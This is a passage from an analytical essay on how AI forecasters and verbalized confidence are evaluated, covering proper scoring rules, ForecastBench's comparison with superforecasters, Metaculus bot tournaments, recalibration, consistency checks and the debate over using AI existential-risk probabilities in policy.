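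A single threshold is a coarse test. At 75%, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer, and they get the same points. Using many thresholds solves this and, as in Schervish's formula, leads back to the squared error. Multiply all the points at each threshold by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, and average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q, so its average is

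q − q²/2 if the answer is right, −q²/2 if it is wrong

This is exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward, so with this weighting the two proposals give a model the same incentives, although one grades what the model states and the other grades what it does.

### Separating the two standards

Most results so far concern the frequency standard, since they compare stated confidence with accuracy on a benchmark. A Bayesian also wants to know whether the stated probabilities are coherent and whether the model acts on them.

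Evaluators can test coherence by asking about rival answers to the same question. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate its own answer and ten alternatives. The total confidence was higher on questions the model got wrong, so a high total is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Damani and colleagues found that after their training, the totals for rival answers clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% on other datasets. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to train for consistency across related answers, and point out that such training often requires no answer key.

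In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested the link between confidence and action. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". In four models without a reasoning mode, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 when the models rated their confidence on a scale of labelled levels, but only 0.02 for token probabilities.

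Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is simply a noisy estimate of correctness, with the model abstaining whenever the estimate is low. He removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer or abstain, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand by an answer.

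This counts against reading stated confidence as an estimate of a frequency and fits better with the betting definition of credence. But a model might also stand by an answer because its training rewarded decisiveness, regardless of how likely the answer is to be right. We can infer a probability from the model's choice only if we know what the model stands to gain and lose.

Kalai and colleagues' penalties would supply those stakes and allow a test that distinguishes the two standards. An evaluator could first ask for stated confidence, then ask the same questions again with confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Suppose Model Y and a new Model W are both right 70% of the time, but Y always states 90% confidence and W always states 70%. Suppose also that both answer every question at the 75% threshold.

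| Model | Stated confidence | Right | Calibrated? | Acts on its stated confidence? | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 90% | 70% | No | Yes | −0.2 |
| W | 70% | 70% | Yes | No | −0.2 |

Y and W lose the same number of points, but for different reasons. Y acts on its stated confidence, which is too high. W's stated confidence is accurate, but W should have abstained every time. Lowering Y's confidence to 70% would stop its losses if Y kept acting on it. W would need training to act on the confidence it already states.

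## What tests of AI forecasts of one-off events measure

A forecasting question, such as whether OpenAI will file to list its shares before March 15, has no answer until later, so a model can't have learned the answer in training, as it could with an exam question. Each event also happens only once. A proper scoring rule can still grade each forecast, but to judge a forecaster's skill, evaluators have to choose a set of many questions and average the scores.

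### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who proved unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical tournaments. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe the test's two kinds of questions. Each two-week round has 250 of each kind. Dataset questions apply a template to a public data series, for example whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year's time. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score gives the two kinds equal weight.

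The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, while AI systems answer new ones every two weeks, so a plain comparison of their average scores would be misleading. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, gives figures that show the problem. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 with known outcomes, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083, and someone who always submitted the current market price would have scored 0.100, which is worse. Over 3,175 market questions, the same strategy would have scored 0.077, which is better than the superforecasters' average on their 57.

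### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench deals with this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question in its main tournament, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score:

Adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

The adjustment uses the market price on the day forecasts are due. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. If the price is 80% and a forecaster says 90%, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 if the event happens and 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17 if it doesn't. The adjustment doesn't reward dishonesty, because a forecaster's own forecast doesn't affect the amount subtracted.

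Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how all the forecasters did. Suppose forecaster X scores 0.10 on one set of questions and Y scores 0.20 on another. A third forecaster, Z, answers both sets and scores 0.15 on the first and 0.27 on the second. Judging by Z's scores, the second set is harder by 0.12, so Y's 0.20 is equivalent to 0.08 on the first set, which is better than X's 0.10. But if Z knows more about the first set's topics, the method will overestimate the difficulty of the second set and rate Y too highly.

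The comparison with superforecasters relies on such links. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, the best AI system when they wrote, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the institute had to compare the two indirectly, through models released in between.

Market prices have a similar weakness when used to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Dominus finds that the average forecaster does better relative to the market on questions where the price is near 50%, so a forecaster who gets many of these has an advantage. The effect seems negligible for the superforecasters, since correcting for their mix of questions changes their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

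### The Brier Index

In March 2026, ForecastBench switched to a scale that is easier to read, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On ForecastBench's index, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench first described the index as strictly proper, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute error, which is not a proper score. With ten independent questions, the forecast with the best expected index is already very close to the forecaster's honest probability. ForecastBench also averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the conversion doesn't change the ranking.

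The index can change even if the forecasts don't. Before converting an adjusted score to the index, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of its whole pool of questions. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though they had made no new forecasts. The pool had become harder for the market to predict. A reader can compare two forecasters' indices on the same day, but a fall from April to August doesn't mean anyone got worse.

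### The claim of parity

In early July 2026, Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. This prompted the Forecasting Research Institute to report later that month, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, how AI systems compared with superforecasters on its benchmark. The top AI system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

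The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the direction tested, 41% of the time. All four values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the institute couldn't rule out equal accuracy.

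But the test was so imprecise that it could easily have missed a real advantage on either side, so finding no difference doesn't show that there is none. By Dominus's figures for August, Cassi's system did better than the superforecasters on market questions by 0.0047 Brier points. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' own adjusted score was about 0.034 wide, seven times that gap.

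The institute similarly warns that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts gets less reliable over time, and that the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by late November.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published a reply, *Not So Fast*, about a week after the institute's post. The company sells forecasts by professional superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but several of its objections are sound.

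Good Judgment objects that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts people made in 2024. Those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which research has found to be more accurate than individuals. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company adds that the human forecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure, and that developers now know what the dataset questions look like and can prepare for them. These are good reasons to doubt that ForecastBench shows superforecasters at their best.

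The comparison also favours the humans because it sets the median forecast of a human crowd against many AI entries that are single models, as a reader pointed out to the Forecasting Research Institute. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. This matters less for Cassi's system, which is itself a kind of crowd.

Good Judgment also disputes the division between market and dataset questions. The institute regards market questions as the better test of judgment about novel events, but one of its examples is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. That can be checked in a climate database, so it closely resembles a dataset question. An AI lead on market questions may therefore be weaker evidence of judgment about novel events than the label suggests.

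Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a further worry from a survey, that because the benchmark tests many AI systems every two weeks, one may eventually beat the human score by luck. The institute calculates p-values for each system separately and doesn't seem to adjust them for Cassi's system being the best of many.

The company's own evidence is weaker. It cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system did no better than the market at forecasting American interest rate decisions, and it says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on them. Its example is a cut in September 2025, to which the superforecasters gave 100% while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, the cut favours the superforecasters by odds of only 1/0.92, or about 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence. If the cut hadn't come, the forecast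 of 100% would have received an infinite penalty under the log score.

### Who beats the market price?

ForecastBench shows tournament entrants a recent market price for each market question, so a system can score well by copying that price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment objects that nobody has shown whether the newer leading systems do something similar.

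Dominus tests whether entries beat the market. Of the 527 entries with enough market questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after a correction for the lucky results that so many tests would produce.

Two entries came close to passing. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on average and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it is fair to leave these two p-values uncorrected because other people had singled out the entries beforehand. That argument is persuasive for the superforecasters, who were part of the benchmark's design, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had already scored well, presumably on many of the same questions.

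The institute's own posts confirm the main parts of this analysis: the use of the market's Brier score to measure difficulty, the prices in the prompts, and the formula for the index. The counts are Dominus's own, although the data and code are public. Dominus goes too far in saying that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were given, because the test uses the price on the due date. Bastani and colleagues explain that entrants see a price that is typically ten days older. By Dominus's figures, the older price has a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077. Someone who copied the older price would therefore appear to lose to the market by about 0.008, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they saw.

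Dominus also makes a rougher comparison with the older price, which supports a milder conclusion. Someone who copied that price on every market question would have an index of 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better.

ForecastBench also runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the market price. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Nearly all of their improvement over always saying 50% therefore came from the price, and submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher.

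Copying the market price is not dishonest. If the price is the best information a system has, a proper scoring rule rewards the system for reporting it, and someone who just wants an accurate probability has no reason to object. The results without prices are more useful to someone who wants forecasts on questions that have no market.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus doesn't need a difficulty adjustment in its FutureEval tournaments, because a team of professional forecasters and a team of bots answer the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, each team had ten members, and there were 99 shared questions. Metaculus picked the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the shared ones.

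It then compares log scores. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the professionals 63%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.63), or about −4.9.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
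| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, gives the latest figure and a p-value of 0.935, from which the last interval follows. The professionals have been ahead every time, but in 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from luck. The summer result is also compatible with a real advantage of several points for either side.

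Compared individually, nine of the ten professionals scored better than every bot in spring, and four of them did in summer. Combining bots seems to help, but only if the bots are good, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

The result also depends on the type of question. In spring, the bot team scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions and +3.47 on 21 numeric ones. Metaculus stresses that these samples are small, but an analyst who chose the question type after seeing the results could declare either side the winner. ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions.

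AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, the site's seasonal open tournament. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. That is impressive, but entrants need not all answer the same questions, and the winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky as well as skilful. The comparison between the professional and bot teams is better evidence of whether humans or AI systems are more accurate.

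### Does recalibration help with new events?

Forecasting tournaments can also test whether frequencies in a class of events bear on a single new event. If a system's past questions form a relevant class, recalibrating its forecasts from its record on them should improve its proper score on new questions. Recalibration should not help on average if every event is too different from the others for the record to matter.

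AI forecasters often use a method called Platt scaling, which replaces each probability p with a new one, p′, such that

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer chooses a and b to fit past outcomes. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, a forecast of 50% stays the same, 70% becomes 78% and 90% becomes 96%. As long as b is positive, the method never changes which of two events the system considers likelier, so any improvement comes from better calibration, not better discrimination.

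In 2024, Phan and colleagues tested an AI system on 177 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. Its Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, which put it ahead, but nobody applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts, which might have improved too. The system's lead of 0.0018 was also tiny. Over 177 questions, it adds up to about 0.32, less than the penalty of 0.36 for a single forecast of 60% on an event that doesn't happen.

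Critics have also questioned the uncorrected score. In a backtest, evaluators try to stop the system from seeing anything written after the forecast date. Critics thought information about the outcomes might have leaked in, because the system's training data could have been more recent than assumed and Google sometimes misdates articles. In September 2024, the researcher Danny Halawi reported informally that the result didn't replicate on a different set of questions.

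Metaculus used bots' forecasts of future events in two of its quarterly tournaments to estimate how much Platt scaling helps. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Both gains were statistically significant, though Metaculus calls them small. By comparison, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best AI models were improving by about 0.016 a year on ForecastBench. The questions differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but Platt scaling seems worth using, given that it has only two adjustable numbers.

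This supports the view that a record on other events can help with a new one, even when all the events are one-offs. The support depends on keeping the questions used to choose a and b separate from those used to measure the gain, since a correction nearly always looks helpful on the outcomes it was fitted to. The gain is an average, and some individual forecasts will have got worse.

Frequentists and Bayesians can both accept this result, but it doesn't settle which class to use. The difference between 0.016 and 0.005 suggests that the type of question matters, and the topic may matter too. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the usual ways of separating calibration from discrimination, including Murphy's, suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, but are hard to apply to tournaments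 with mixed topics.

Platt scaling, like other corrections applied to each forecast separately, can make forecasts incoherent. Setting the intercept a to 0 keeps the probabilities of an event and its negation adding up to 100%, but the probabilities of three or more rival outcomes may not.

### A contest that could settle the comparison

To find out whether AI systems are as accurate as superforecasters, evaluators should have both answer the same questions on the same day. Evaluators would then not need to adjust for question difficulty, and neither side would have access to later news. Either both sides or neither should see that day's market price. If evaluators recalibrate one side's forecasts using its past record, they should do the same for the other side.

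The evaluators should also name the competing systems and the classes of questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Good Judgment would like regular updates, several question formats and time horizons, and questions nominated by people with real decisions to make. These requests are reasonable and wouldn't favour either side if everyone worked under the same rules. Superforecasters could enter both individually and in teams, which would show how much of their accuracy comes from discussion.

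Such a contest would need many questions. The 99 questions in the spring Metaculus tournament gave a margin of error of 3.6 points. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 1,300 questions, or thirteen tournaments of that size, if future questions are independent and their scores vary as much. ForecastBench includes that many in three rounds, although many questions within a round may depend on the same events. Judging each class separately with the same precision would take about 1,300 questions per class.

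The result would still apply only to questions like those in the contest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, gives the example of conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

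## Probabilities for events whose outcome will not be known in time

Suppose a government asks an AI system how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and the system answers 3%. Officials have to decide this year how to respond, so they can't wait for the outcome to score the forecast. They also have no close class of past cases to count.

### The case against using such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore probability estimates of AI existential risk. In their view, a state that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, owes them an explanation, and a probability alone doesn't provide one. A forecaster could justify the probability with past cases, a theory or a track record, but they think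 none of these is available for AI existential risk.

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the difference from car insurance is one of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

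A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

Probabilities for such events can rest only on personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither group's estimates much.

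Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use a forecaster's track record to tell whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine a forecaster F who always states the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same except when the true probability is below 1%, and then says 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different events, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better log score than G. With the Brier score, F would need about a trillion.

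These figures are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, and only the thousand or so to which G gives 1% would matter. An evaluator could also ask only about rare events. If a system gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, that is fairly strong evidence of exaggeration, because at least one would happen 95% of the time if the forecasts were sound. Exaggeration of rare risks can therefore sometimes be detected, but it is harder to find 300 events similar enough to human extinction for the result to be relevant.

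### Why a decision needs a number anyway

Bayesians reply that officials can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $200 billion. If officials weigh costs by their probability, the safeguard is worth buying when the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.5%. A government that declines to buy it is acting as if the chance were lower, and people can't challenge that number unless someone states it.

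A Bayesian who is unsure of the right probability can still give one. Someone who gives equal weight to 1% and one in a million should use the average, about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this pull towards the higher figure as a source of inflated estimates, while a Bayesian regards it as the correct response to a real possibility that the risk is 1%.

They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible for policies with other benefits, but it rules out any policy whose only benefit is reducing the risk, just as an estimate of zero would. Aryeh Englander made a related objection in a comment at AI Snake Oil, the blog that published the essay. He asks how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary if the estimates are unreliable. They answer that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their probabilities. That is a defensible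 political principle, but it isn't evidence about how likely the event is.

The Bayesian reply has limits too. We can infer from the government's refusal only that it is acting on some number below 0.5%. Officials need a number, but that doesn't give them a reason to adopt the AI system's 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor say their objection to such probabilities is empirical, not one of principle, so the two sides could agree if there were a way to test the 3% before 2100.

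### Checking forecasts against each other

One possible test compares the system's forecasts with each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) check whether a system's answers to related questions are related in the way the true answers must be. For example, Argentina can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a system that gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving. If the system says 40%, at least one of its forecasts is wrong, although the check can't show which. In their tests, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were very inconsistent. For instance, they sometimes forecast a worse sporting record for a later year, although a record can only improve.

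A system might give 0.30 to A, 0.25 to "A and B" and 0.15 to "A and not B". If A happens, exactly one of the other two must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 0.30, not 0.40. If the system uses its probabilities as prices for tickets that pay $1, an opponent can sell it the tickets on "A and B" and "A and not B" for 40 cents in total, and buy a ticket on A from it for 30 cents.

| What happens | The system collects | The system pays out | Net result, including prices |
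|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| A and not B | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Not A | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, also measure a violation by the profit an opponent can guarantee, but they base payments on the log score instead of fixed prices. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation give a violation of about 0.01, which they chose as the threshold for failure. They allow smaller violations because a system's answers vary a little from run to run. The example above gives 0.0096, so it just passes. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its negation also miss 100% by ten points, but they give 0.057 because the log score is much stricter near 0 and 1. The paper also uses a frequentist measure, which treats each forecast as the share of simulated worlds in which the event happens and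 expresses the mismatch in standard deviations.

### How well consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to forecasters built on eight language models, asking each question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check more than half the time. The questions, drawn from forecasting sites and news articles, all concerned events in the summer of 2024, so the researchers could compare consistency with Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

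| Check, scored by guaranteed profit | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The frequentist measure did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten checks. But part of the correlation may be due simply to stronger models doing better at both tasks. The models' error rates on MMLU, a set of exam questions, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the guaranteed-profit figures for all ten checks.

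Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models 14 related questions about the next day's return on a stock, and calculated the largest profit an opponent could guarantee per dollar staked. In the worked example this would be 3.3 cents, since the stakes add up to $3. The average profit was 0.2 cents for the most coherent model and 20 cents for the least coherent. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.91. Like calibration, coherence depended on the prompt, and irrelevant details could make the forecasts ten times as incoherent.

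### Why passing isn't enough

A system would pass a coherence test if it gave A, "A and B" and "A and not B" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, or of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, because in each case the last two add up to the first. It can therefore be coherent and still badly wrong, like Kadane's forecaster who is sure of rain on odd-numbered days.

As with incoherent pairs of credences, correcting the numbers improves accuracy only slightly. In the worked example, the smallest correction changes them to 0.333, 0.217 and 0.117 and reduces the total squared error by 0.0033. If A doesn't happen, a system that gave it 0.002 would have a squared error 0.11 lower on that claim alone than a system that gave it the corrected 0.333.

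When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on others. Training for accuracy, however, may improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding that training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced the profit an opponent could make from its inconsistencies, even though the model was not trained for consistency. Consistency may therefore be largely a by-product of forecasting skill. If so, consistency could stop predicting accuracy once developers train for it directly, a danger Paleka and colleagues acknowledge.

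A failed check proves there is an error somewhere, but the system may still be better than the alternatives. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, on positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board should not change the evaluation. In 20% of the tests, its evaluations of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.

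### Do people's short-term records carry over?

Another way to test a system is to grade it on questions that resolve soon and assume that the grade also holds for distant ones. Some of the best evidence about people comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

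On questions about nuclear weapons, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034 and the generalists' was 0.057. Nearly all of the difference came from discrimination, since both groups were well calibrated. The specialists' score worsened from 0.02 for five-year forecasts to 0.05 for 25-year ones, but someone who always said 0% would have scored 0.12 over 25 years. On questions about borders, the specialists had no advantage, and errors grew about 2.5 times faster with the horizon than they did for nuclear weapons. Skill at five years therefore carried over to 25 years on nuclear weapons, but specialist knowledge wasn't a reliable sign of skill on borders.

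This evidence is thin because the first group had only 13 forecasters and the second 34, and all the changes in nuclear status involved India, Pakistan or North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They project that the nuclear specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after a century, but such a forecast is easy to beat when events are rare.

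The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, where a good record was little help. The nuclear specialists gave it a lower probability over 25 years than the generalists did, 11% against 18%, and scored better because no war happened. But for the next century, the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 and the generalists 0.73.

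The persuasion tournament lets us compare short-term accuracy with views about extinction more directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by 2025. The correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy favoured neither optimists nor pessimists. Nobody knows yet which long-term estimates are right, so this result doesn't show that short-term accuracy fails to carry over to long-term questions.

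The results suggest that forecasting skill may not carry over fully from one subject to another. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier advice that, if we must rely on anyone's extinction estimates, we should rely on those of forecasting experts, not AI experts.

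### Do AI systems' records carry over?

The evidence on AI systems covers much shorter periods. *LEAP* (2026), which tests a forecasting method at horizons of 7, 30 and 60 days, notes that forecasting gets harder as the horizon lengthens. In *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026), researchers fitted a Platt correction on one set of data and applied it unchanged to another. Calibration error generally rose the further ahead the model predicted, as it relied more on its own earlier predictions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that models that predict series of numbers were less well calibrated when they built a long forecast from many short steps than when they used fewer, longer ones. A correction that works for forecasts a month ahead may therefore be too weak for forecasts a decade ahead.

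Evidence on whether calibration carries over to new subjects is mixed. *CHAIN* (2026) reports that its forecasting method kept its calibration advantage on unfamiliar forecasting tasks. *CALIBER* (2026) found that training models on mathematics also improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, though it says that calibration on unfamiliar tasks remains challenging. Damani and colleagues' model was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether confidence signals from a model's internal states transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics, and found no stable improvement. These comparisons may show which method is better, but an official who relies on a single figure of 3% needs to know how far off that figure is likely to be.

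A record may also fail to carry over from one model to the next, and developers will replace today's systems many times before 2100. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a "companion" to estimate one model's confidence and then applied it to other models. The companion often helped but worked less consistently on later versions of models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward.

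### What would justify relying on a short-term record

Evaluators could justify using short-term scores to judge long-term forecasts by showing that the former predict long-term scores where both are available. They would have to save several AI systems unchanged, score them on questions that resolve within a year, and record their forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. If the systems that did best early on also did best later, and their stated probabilities still matched how often the events happened, short-term scores would be good evidence about long-term ones. The pattern would also have to hold for events with low probabilities and in subjects that the evaluators hadn't used to find it.

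Old predictions can't easily replace such a study. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that vague wording often makes them hard to score. Even a precise prediction, such as a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people by 2000, may not include a probability. The first useful results may arrive in 2028, when the questions in Paleka and colleagues' set of 3,000 consistency checks resolve, and in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions resolves.

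Evaluators could at least test the earlier steps in a forecast of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at forecasting AI milestones is measurable and gives some evidence about later milestone forecasts. The system's 3% might be the product of a 30% chance that AI will be able to run large companies without human help by 2035 and a 10% chance of extinction if that happens. Evaluators could then score the 30% in 2035, along with many other milestone forecasts, but they would still have no way to score the 10%.
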